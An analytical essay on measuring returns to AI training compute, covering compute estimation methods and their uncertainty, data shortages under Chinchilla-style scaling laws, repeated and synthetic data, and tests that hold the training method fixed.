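Suppose a developer doubles its compute budget. The price of renting a chip for an hour rises by 30%, as it did in early 2026 according to Epoch AI, so the doubled budget buys only 1.54 times as much compute. Serving customers used to take 30% of the developer's chips and now takes 50%, so research gets only 1.1 times as much compute as before. If the developer then gives its final training run 9% of the research compute instead of 10%, the run is almost the same size as last year's. An outsider who saw a doubled budget and a disappointing model might conclude that returns to compute had collapsed, even though the new model was trained with no more compute than the old one.

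These numbers are invented, apart from the price rise, but OpenAI's R&D spending did nearly double from 2024 to 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank. Construction can also make spending rise faster than training compute, because the owner of a typical one-gigawatt data centre pays much of its $38 billion up-front cost before anyone can train a model there.

Training compute can also grow while spending stays flat. If a developer raised its final run from 10% to 50% of a fixed research compute budget, the run would use five times as much compute, a full year of growth on the long-run trend. The developer would have to give up many experiments, and it could not raise the share fivefold again.

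### Two ways to estimate a run's compute

Spending figures are a poor substitute for an estimate of a training run's compute. When a developer does not publish an estimate, researchers can calculate one from the model or the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes both methods.

To calculate it from the model, they use the formula

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. *Compute FLOPs*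 applies the formula to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The result is 3.15e23 FLOP.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. For these models, N must include only the active parameters.

To calculate compute from the hardware, researchers use

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

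Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in a run. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that large runs never come close to the peak because chips often have to wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation. It prefers the first formula when it knows enough about the model, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation.

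OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. The usual figure comes from a leaked account that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, a copy of that account, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 has a peak speed of 312e12 operations per second. With the middle of each range, the calculation is

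25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × 312e12 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9e25 and 2.4e25 FLOP. According to the same leak, GPT-4 trained on about 13 trillion tokens and used about 280 billion parameters per token, so the first formula also gives 2.2e25 FLOP. Mistakenly using all of GPT-4's roughly 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4e26 FLOP, which is more than six times too high.

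The agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all the numbers come from one leak, and whoever compiled it may have calculated some of them from the others. Epoch AI marks its entry for GPT-4 as "speculative", its lowest confidence rating.

Now take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size that xAI built to train Grok 3. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990e12 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the cluster trains a model for three months at 40% utilisation, the total is

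100,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 990e12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

This is about 14 times GPT-4's training compute. The cluster has only four times as many chips as GPT-4's, and faster chips account for most of the difference.

### How far wrong an estimate can be

An outsider may be able to count a data centre's chips from satellite images, but the other terms are harder to observe. The next table shows the 100,000-chip run under different assumptions.

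| Assumptions | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| 90 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers | 3.1e26 |
| 30% utilisation | 2.3e26 |
| 50% utilisation | 3.8e26 |
| 60 days | 2.1e26 |
| 180 days | 6.2e26 |
| 8-bit numbers at 35% utilisation | 5.4e26 |
| Lowest combination: 60 days, 30%, 16-bit | 1.5e26 |
| Highest combination: 180 days, 35%, 8-bit | 1.1e27 |

The number format matters because an H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. SemiAnalysis reports that developers have reached 35% utilisation with 8-bit numbers on very large runs, and calculates that 100,000 H100s could perform about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days at that rate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that 16-bit training at 50% utilisation and 8-bit training at 25% perform the same number of operations per second, so knowing the total is not enough to determine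 the format. Epoch AI's database also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, even if a 16-bit operation improves the model more. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore report nearly twice the FLOP from the same chips, and if the extra operations improve the model less, the return to compute will appear to fall.

Reinforcement learning makes utilisation harder to estimate. The model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. In a study of two Chinese developers, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of no more than about 20% for reinforcement learning. If the 100,000 chips spent the three months on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, they would perform about 8e25 FLOP, a quarter of the original estimate. As developers put more of their training time into reinforcement learning, analysts who keep assuming 40% will overestimate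 compute by a growing margin.

The highest combination in the table is seven times the lowest, a wider gap than a year's growth in the largest runs. Comparing two models adds more error because both compute estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's best grade, "confident", means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate. If two models have this grade and their errors are independent, the ratio of their compute is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. An estimated fivefold increase could then be anything from almost no increase to more than twentyfold.

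Some errors in compute estimates cancel out when two training runs are compared. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for both runs and both achieved 30%, the estimated ratio of their compute is still right. Averaging over many models also reduces error, which is why Epoch AI can give a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year for long-run growth in training compute, although many of the individual estimates are poor. But disputes about a slowdown usually depend on one or two recent models, which are too few for averaging to help.

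### What to count

Even an analyst with complete records would have to decide which compute to include, and the total depends most on whether they count only the final training run or all R&D compute. Press reports based on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it estimated that OpenAI's research compute for 2024 cost $2 billion and its total R&D compute cost $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5, cost slightly less than $500 million, or 9.6% of the R&D total.

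About $4.5 billion, two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, went to experiments and other development work, such as generating training data. This figure relies on investor documents that used projections for the last quarter of 2024, and on rough estimates of the cost of each final training run. But final runs would have to cost five times Epoch AI's estimate to make up half of R&D compute spending, so the finding that most of it went to other work is fairly safe.

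Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had to disclose that spending when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without one family of video models, for which the estimates are especially uncertain.

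Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs, which took 9.6% of the spending, would have used about 18% of its R&D FLOP.

Testing whether returns have fallen requires the compute used in the final training run, since that is the compute in a scaling law. R&D compute is the right figure for forecasting algorithmic progress, which depends on experiments. Dividing a model's improvement by the growth in R&D compute measures how productive the whole research programme was, but doesn't show whether a larger training run would have helped.

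Leaving post-training out of compute estimates used to make little difference. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, so the omission understated total compute by about 1%. Developers then began to expand reinforcement learning. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with pre-training in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect that rate to last much more than a year, but even a short period of such growth makes pre-training compute a poor measure of the total. An analyst who counts only pre-training compute will attribute to it gains that came from post-training, and will therefore overestimate its return.

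Failed runs belong in R&D compute. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 1e26 FLOP, then starts again and finishes a model with 2e26. The developer has used 3e26 FLOP, but only 2e26 of it contributed to the model's capability. Smaller failures within a run are easy to miscount. According to the leaked account, GPT-4's utilisation was low partly because failures forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. The account's utilisation figure therefore already includes the lost work, and an analyst who also shortened the run to exclude the interruptions would subtract that work twice.

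The hardest case is a model that learns from a larger one. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably learned partly from larger models, for instance by training on text those models wrote. Generating such text can take more compute than training on it. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion active parameters would use 1e25 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on those tokens would take 3e24 FLOP.

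Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should also include the compute that trained the larger one, but leaves the question open. If training the large model took 2e26 FLOP, the small model's total is 3e24, 1.3e25 or more than 2e26 FLOP, depending on what one includes. The lowest figure covers only the last step of training. A rival without its own large model couldn't get the same result with that much compute, so treating it as the whole input greatly exaggerates the return. If the developer also sells the large model or uses it to train others, counting all of its training compute toward one small model understates the return.

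### The largest runs and the best models

Epoch AI estimated the fivefold yearly growth in training compute from language models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. At that rate, training compute would grow by about 1.75 OOM in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most of the best models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exceeded GPT-4's compute by less than 0.5 OOM (a factor of 3).

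Suppose a capability index rose by 20 points over those two and a half years. Dividing by the growth of the largest runs gives a gain of 11 points per OOM. Dividing by 0.48 OOM, the most that a threefold increase allows, gives at least 42. Even before adjusting either figure for better algorithms, an analyst who used the first would underestimate the gain per OOM by a factor of almost four.

It is a mistake to combine the compute of some models with the capability of others. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger models that did not clearly beat the leaders. It belongs in a record of how large training runs have become, but its compute did not contribute to the scores of o3 or Claude.

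The growth in compute used for the largest training runs shows whether developers can still get the money, chips and power for bigger runs. It is the right trend for planning data centres or predicting when some model will pass a regulatory threshold. An analyst who wants to know how much compute was behind the improvement users saw needs the training compute of the best models. That figure makes compute seem more productive than it is for a typical developer, because developers of the best models tend to have unusually good methods.

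The compute used to train the best models can grow slowly even when developers have plenty of chips. After ChatGPT's release, demand for AI grew so quickly that running a model became a large part of its total cost, and Erdil argues that this led developers to train smaller models on more data. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-4's total, though the estimate could be off by a factor of 2. Post-training then offered a cheaper way to improve these smaller models. The companies kept building data centres, so by September 2025 each training run used a smaller share of their compute than before. Epoch AI expected that training compute could rise sharply again.

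Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so it is uncertain whether the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year. In September 2026 it still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. If the trend had continued, the record should have passed 3e27 FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed, or developers had completed larger runs without publishing enough information to estimate their size. Hardware for a 3e27 FLOP run existed by November 2026, when the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, enough for about 4.6e27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation.

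## When a shortage of data looks like falling returns to compute

Training needs data as well as compute, so even an exact figure for training compute would not be enough to explain why a larger model improved less than expected. A developer with ten times as many chips and no new text will get a smaller improvement than before. On a graph of capability against compute, this looks like falling returns to compute, although the cause is a shortage of data.

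### A worked example

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula that separates the effects of model size and data. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team trained to follow it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the minimum error, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the error added because the model is too small to learn every pattern in the language, and the third is the error added because there is too little training text.

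Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a published chart. They found that DeepMind's coefficients fitted them poorly, partly because its fitting software had stopped too early. Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, takes 3.6e25 FLOP to train by the 6 × N × D rule, where N is parameters and D is tokens. Two hypothetical developers start from this model and each increase training compute tenfold three times. One has no new text, so it uses all the extra compute on a larger model. The other multiplies both parameters and tokens by about 3.2 at each step.

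| Training compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor, data fixed | Error above the floor, both growing | Tokens needed if both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6e25 | 0.0760 | 0.0760 | 15 trillion |
| 3.6e26 | 0.0515 | 0.0505 | 47 trillion |
| 3.6e27 | 0.0405 | 0.0336 | 150 trillion |
| 3.6e28 | 0.0356 | 0.0223 | 474 trillion |

When both inputs grow, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the remaining error. With data fixed, successive tenfold increases remove 32%, then 21%, then 12%. The formula's coefficients are the same in both cases. The gains shrink because the data term stays at 0.0316, and a larger model cannot reduce the error below that. An analyst who saw only compute and error would conclude that the return to compute had fallen by almost two-thirds.

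After the first step, the two developers' errors differ by only 0.001, on a total of about 1.87. At the start, the model's limited size accounts for more of the error (0.0444) than its limited data does, so enlarging the model alone gives nearly the full gain. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the original losses off the chart only to within about 0.01, and an outsider looking at benchmark scores has much less precision. One larger run may therefore not reveal a data shortage.

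The exact figures depend on the fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the same formula to 217 of the runs and gets a data exponent of 0.459 instead of 0.366. With those coefficients, data matters less at this scale, and the developer with no new text does slightly better for the first two steps and falls behind only at the third. The example also goes far beyond the original experiments, which used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The general pattern of a shortage that shows up late and then gets worse is more reliable than the numbers.

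### How much text is left

If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split the increase equally between parameters and tokens, they need about 2.2 times as many tokens every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at only 3% a year.

Developers have been able to ignore this because they started with a small part of a large stock. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate how long that can last. They estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). Developers can use perhaps 10% to 40% of it without noticeably harming the model, but they can also train on the same text several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock is around 300 trillion tokens.

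Training datasets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On that trend, Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028 and about 5e28 FLOP of compute. Many developers instead train smaller, cheaper models on more text than is optimal for the compute. If they use five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the text runs out a year earlier, at about 6e27 FLOP. The largest known data centre in November 2026 could complete a run of that size in about four months.

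Mixture-of-experts models use up text even faster. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements in which these models needed about three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as ordinary ones. At the high end of that range, a run of 4e27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, while the datasets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 reached only about 40 trillion.

Other sources could extend the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, enough to delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy. Images and video are more accessible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggests that they might increase the stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that developers care about. Whether it does is uncertain,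 and so is how much text a second of video can replace. When Epoch AI combined text, images, video and audio in 2024, its estimate for 2030 ran from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, a 50-fold range.

### Training on the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is another pass over the old text, which researchers call an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues made the first large study of its value in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with a smaller number, the effective data:

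effective data = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. The first extra pass counts almost as much as new text, and each later pass counts for less, so all the passes together can never be worth more than U × (1 + R\*) unique tokens. Up to about four passes over the same data were nearly as good as fresh data.

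In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Later experiments found that it does become harmful. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on up to 6 billion unique tokens and found that each additional pass did more damage than the last, especially in large models. They represent the damage as a penalty added to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest version is

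penalty = P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty rises with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique data.

A developer short of data can waste compute by dividing it badly between model size and passes over the data. In one test, Lovelace and colleagues had 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP of compute. The ordinary Chinchilla law gave a model of 700 million parameters and ten passes, while their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 20.4 for the first model and 17.7 for the second. Someone who knew only the compute and the first result would have underestimated what that compute could achieve.

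*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each training run on repeated text with a run of the same size on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes in models with few tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models with many. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted error came at 164 million parameters and about five passes. Beyond that point, every way of using more compute within the tested range made the model worse, so the return to compute was negative.

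But the limit depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual recipe, the models soon overfitted, meaning that they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting new text. Weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, prevents this if it is strong enough. With up to 30 times the standard amount, error kept falling as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models reduced error further. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited compute, the best combination would need 5.17 times less data than the usual recipe to reach the same error. At their historical growth rate, datasets take almost two years to grow by that factor.

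All these models were tiny by commercial standards, and those in the repetition experiments of 2025 and 2026 had at most about 2 billion parameters. Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* disagreed about whether the results apply to datasets of trillions of tokens. One suggested that extra passes over such datasets might lose value sooner because the datasets already repeat the same content in different words, and twenty explanations of the same equation teach little more than ten. Others replied that new text keeps helping because it contains more examples of rare things, which a model learns last.

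If the results carry over, repeating data could hide a shortage for one more tenfold increase in compute. In the worked example, the first tenfold increase with both inputs growing needs 47 trillion tokens, or about three passes over the original 15 trillion, which should hurt performance little. The second increase needs ten passes and the third needs 32, far more than the experiments support. A developer's token count would not show the difference because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, standard scaling laws treat repeated and fresh tokens alike. A company could report 150 trillion training tokens and have only 15 trillion different ones.

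### Turning compute into data

Developers can also have models write new training data. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Quantity is therefore no obstacle, but a model that simply trains on another model's output can lose the variety of human writing. Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a developer can have a model write many programs, test them and keep the ones that pass.

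Epoch AI speculatively estimated how much compute it would take to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. If the current model uses ten times as much compute on each answer by reasoning step by step, its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Producing a full training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, so synthetic data would roughly double the total compute.

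When data generation starts to take half of a developer's compute, returns to compute appear to fall, but only once. If the developer raises its total compute tenfold and uses half of it to generate data, the training run grows only fivefold, or 0.7 OOM. An index that gains 12 points per OOM of training compute would rise by 8.4 points, so an analyst who counted all the compute would see a 30% fall in the return. An analyst who counted only the final training run would see no fall. If generation continued to take half of the total, the next tenfold increase would add the full 12 points. The return would keep falling only if data generation took an ever larger share, or if the data got worse. Epoch AI thinks quality may stop improving where checks are imperfect, because a flawed checker lets through bad answers however many the model generates.

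Reinforcement learning needs much less human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions to train its R1 model to reason, and that the model generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts from them. Good problems with checkable answers become the scarce input. Developers have far fewer of these outside mathematics and programming, especially where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

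Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data is already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs, but that reinforcement learning kept overall progress going in 2025. This is plausible, but Forethought does not measure the lost gains. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since early 2026, so if OpenAI was short of data, substitutes or other improvements more than made up for it.

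### Better data counts as better algorithms

The Chinchilla formula counts tokens without regard to what they contain. Its coefficients apply to one kind of text and change when a developer switches to better text. Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality (how well it demonstrates a skill) and its coverage (which skills it includes). A developer can have trillions of tokens and still lack coverage. Press reports claimed that this happened with coding data for OpenAI's Orion model in 2024.

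Developers also have to trade data quality against quantity. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which keeping only about 10% of the raw web text gave the best results. Such strict filtering raises the average quality of the tokens but leaves fewer of them, so the developer has to start repeating text sooner. If the developer instead adds worse text after using up the best, each new token will help less, even if the token count grows on schedule.

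Most accounts of AI progress omit better data as an input. Filtering a dataset, or replacing forum posts with textbooks, can improve a model without changing the number of parameters or tokens, so the estimate of training compute stays the same. Analysts count the improvement as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explicitly includes data quality among these gains. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data matters far more than most changes to algorithms, and that analyses based on FLOP miss this.

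A shortage of better data can therefore be mistaken for falling returns. In the earlier invented example, the index gained 12 points per OOM, and effective compute grew by 1.2 OOM a year, 0.5 of it from algorithmic progress. If half of that algorithmic progress came from better data, and the data stopped improving, effective compute would grow by 0.95 OOM a year and the index by 11.4 points. An analyst who still assumed 0.5 OOM from algorithms would divide 11.4 by 1.2 and conclude that the return had fallen by about a fifth, to 9.5 points per OOM, when it was still 12.

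Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it passes the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can collect demonstrations of skills that people already have, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, since reinforcement learning already does it in some areas, but expects the requirement to slow progress.

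### Input slowdown or falling returns?

A data shortage is arguably an input slowdown, because data is an input and developers have stopped adding it as fast as before. In the worked example, the developer with fixed data could return to the other developer's path by obtaining more text. The formula hasn't changed, and compute is still worth as much to a developer with enough data. Developers can also ease the shortage by licensing archives, as OpenAI has done with Stack Overflow and several publishers, by paying experts, or by generating data themselves.

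The opposing case is that returns to compute really do diminish when data runs out, because a developer gets less for its money. Economists define diminishing returns as what happens when a producer adds more of one input while another stays fixed, as when a farmer adds workers to the same field. More text would help, but only if someone could supply it at a reasonable price. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 90 trillion tokens, slightly less than the additional text needed for the second step of the worked example. The wages would be comparable to the largest cloud companies' entire capital spending for 2026.

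A slowdown caused by a shortage of data can be correctly described as either an input slowdown or diminishing returns to compute. The first description explains what happened, but for a forecast, the price and quality of substitutes for the missing data matter more. If developers can restore the old gains with data that costs little compared with the compute, the slowdown will end when they obtain it. If every substitute is much worse or much more expensive, the slowdown will last until someone finds a better method, just as it would if returns had fallen for any other reason.

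A developer could test whether a shortage of data explains a slowdown by training three models with the same method and the same large amount of compute. The first would use only the existing text, repeated as often as is useful. The second would use enough fresh text of the same quality to keep data growing in step with model size, and the third would fill the gap with synthetic data. If even the second model fell short of the old trend, returns to compute would have fallen for some reason other than data. If the second returned to the trend and the first did not, the cause was a shortage of data. The third model would show whether synthetic data could make up for that shortage, and the developer could measure how much compute it took to generate.

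The runs would have to be large enough for the shortage to matter. In the worked example, the first two models would be almost indistinguishable after one tenfold increase, but after three such increases the first would have about 60% more error above the floor. A developer with too little fresh text for the second model could run the comparison on smaller models and restrict the first one's data. Chai and Xiong did this with repeated text, and their models trained on fresh text did better at the same compute, as expected if the other models lacked an input. But a small experiment can't show how well synthetic data replaces fresh text in the largest runs, and the long-term forecast depends mainly on that.

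## Measuring returns while the training method is held fixed

The cleanest way to test whether returns to compute have fallen is to vary only compute. A developer trains models of several sizes with one training recipe, gives each enough fresh data for its size, and fits a curve to their losses. The developer then extends the curve to a larger model and records the forecast loss before training it. A loss clearly above the forecast means returns have fallen. If developers are only adding compute more slowly, each new model improves on the last by a smaller amount, but its loss still matches the curve.

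### Predicting the next model

Developers usually fit the curve

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the floor, as in the Chinchilla formula. Suppose the floor is 1.800, the last model's loss was 1.860, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the error above the floor. The forecast is then 1.840 for a model with ten times the compute and 1.849 for one with three times. A result of 1.849 is therefore on the curve after a threefold increase, but after a tenfold increase it means that the model made little more than half of the expected gain.

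OpenAI ran this test on GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after the main run began, accurately predicted the final loss. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes a similar test with a somewhat larger model. Meta extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude to predict how well its 405-billion-parameter model would answer a set of science questions, and the forecast was slightly too low. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a run above 1e26 FLOP.

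The best recent example is from particle physics, where *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to runs of up to 3e18 FLOP, then trained five larger models, the largest using 113 times that compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. The two forecasts in the example above (1.840 and 1.849) differ by about 0.5%, so even a method this accurate would sometimes fail to distinguish an input slowdown from a fall in returns.

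Forecasts for language models can be much worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. That is accurate enough for planning a dataset, but the error is large compared with the effect of more compute: with the exponent from 2020, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 11%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those fitted to small models are unreliable.

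A poor result may mean the forecast was wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates. If the true exponent is 0.01 smaller than the fitted one, the predicted error above the floor is about 2% too low after one tenfold increase and nearly 10% too low after four. Before trusting the curve, a developer can set aside its largest pilot models, check whether a curve fitted to the smaller ones predicts their results, and repeat runs with different random starting points.

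Developers also rarely keep one training method for long. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "ladder" of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, on which the company tests every proposed change. Changes that pass become part of the next baseline, so the company then needs a new curve. The company also runs most of its architecture experiments at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter but typically trains its main model at 500 to 1,000, to keep it cheap to run. A model trained this way has a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved, which an outsider might mistake for falling returns.

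A change in training method can also hide a fall in returns. Meta compared its new method with Llama 4 Maverick's using a series of small models, and *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new method reaches the same capability with less than a tenth of the compute. An analyst who plotted both generations on one curve would attribute to compute a gain that came from the better method.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

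Outsiders can try a rougher version of the test on open models, because some developers release several sizes trained by nearly the same method. Whitfill and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Under their theory, the logarithm of the time horizon must rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute as long as the algorithms stay the same.

The analysis used 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Llama's horizons were also measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. The regression gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all of them. That shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the different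 starting levels. A figure of 100% would mean that all the lines were perfectly straight and parallel.

The lines levelled off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this happened because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters was very different for each. Falling returns as models grow could also produce this pattern. They corrected for the differing ratios by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The shared slope then explained 94.9% of the variation.

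Based on the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data, the smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on so much text that it used over five times the minimum compute needed to reach its loss. The largest, with 405 billion, used almost exactly the minimum. Going from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion is a 9-fold increase in raw compute but about a 28-fold increase in corrected compute. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion is a 6-fold increase in raw compute and about a 9-fold increase in corrected compute. Raw compute understates the first step much more than the second, so the early return looks too steep and the later one seems to drop.

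Some of the levelling-off may be real. When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope change with compute, the fit improved to 0.972 and the slope declined as models grew. They treat this as weak evidence because a more flexible curve nearly always fits better. They also don't consider the overall test decisive. It covers two model families, and the largest model was trained with less than 4e25 FLOP, so the test can't show whether the slope holds for the bigger runs of 2025 and 2026.

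### Lower loss without more useful models

A model's loss can keep following its scaling curve while its usefulness improves more slowly. Loss is an average over all the text in a test set, and some of that text matters much more to users than the rest. Suppose 90% of the test text is casual conversation and 10% is technical writing. If a larger model gets better only at predicting the conversation, its average loss still falls, but engineers will not notice any improvement.

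In the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) gives the more extreme example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. The model would keep getting better at prediction, but the extra rhymes would not make it more capable. Ord thinks something similar has happened to real models. They have already trained on most books, and more Reddit comments help little.

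Ord separates three things that people call "scaling": the scaling laws for loss, the yearly growth in training compute, and the practical gain, which is how much more useful a tenfold increase in compute makes a model. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, but expects compute to drive AI progress only about half as strongly as it has since 2020. Ord believes that compute growth and the practical gain have both declined. By Ord's estimate, yearly growth in pre-training compute for leading models fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold, which is an input slowdown. A decline in the practical gain would be a fall in returns.

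Ord's main evidence for the second claim is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, researchers needed entirely new benchmarks to measure what it could do. In Ord's view, GPT-4.5's gains covered about half of one benchmark, and OpenAI soon shelved the model.

One commenter on Ord's post objected that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on the software engineering test SWE-Bench. Another noted that the earlier jumps had taken far more than ten times the compute. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment quoted there, argued that GPT-4.5 was very impressive next to the original GPT-4 and disappointed people only because they compared it with newer models that used better methods and perhaps a third of its compute. Ord replied that GPT-4 had also improved through later post-training. He argued that if OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same post-training, the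 extra compute added little, and if it did not, it presumably thought the model wasn't worth the effort.

The size of the step weakens Ord's case considerably, because with constant returns a tenfold increase should bring only a little over half the gain of the 70-fold increases between earlier GPT models. The disagreement over post-training also means the comparison did not hold the training method fixed, so it cannot distinguish a low return to pre-training from a lack of post-training. Ord accepts that the evidence is subjective and disputable.

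Some evidence suggests that loss tracks capability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that in small models, scores on other tasks followed loss along a single curve, whether the developer had repeated or paraphrased the training text. This counts against the idea that a lower loss achieved with poorer data brings less capability, at least for those two kinds of data. But a single curve can flatten, so that each further drop in loss improves the scores less. Nobody has shown that models thousands of times larger follow the same curve.

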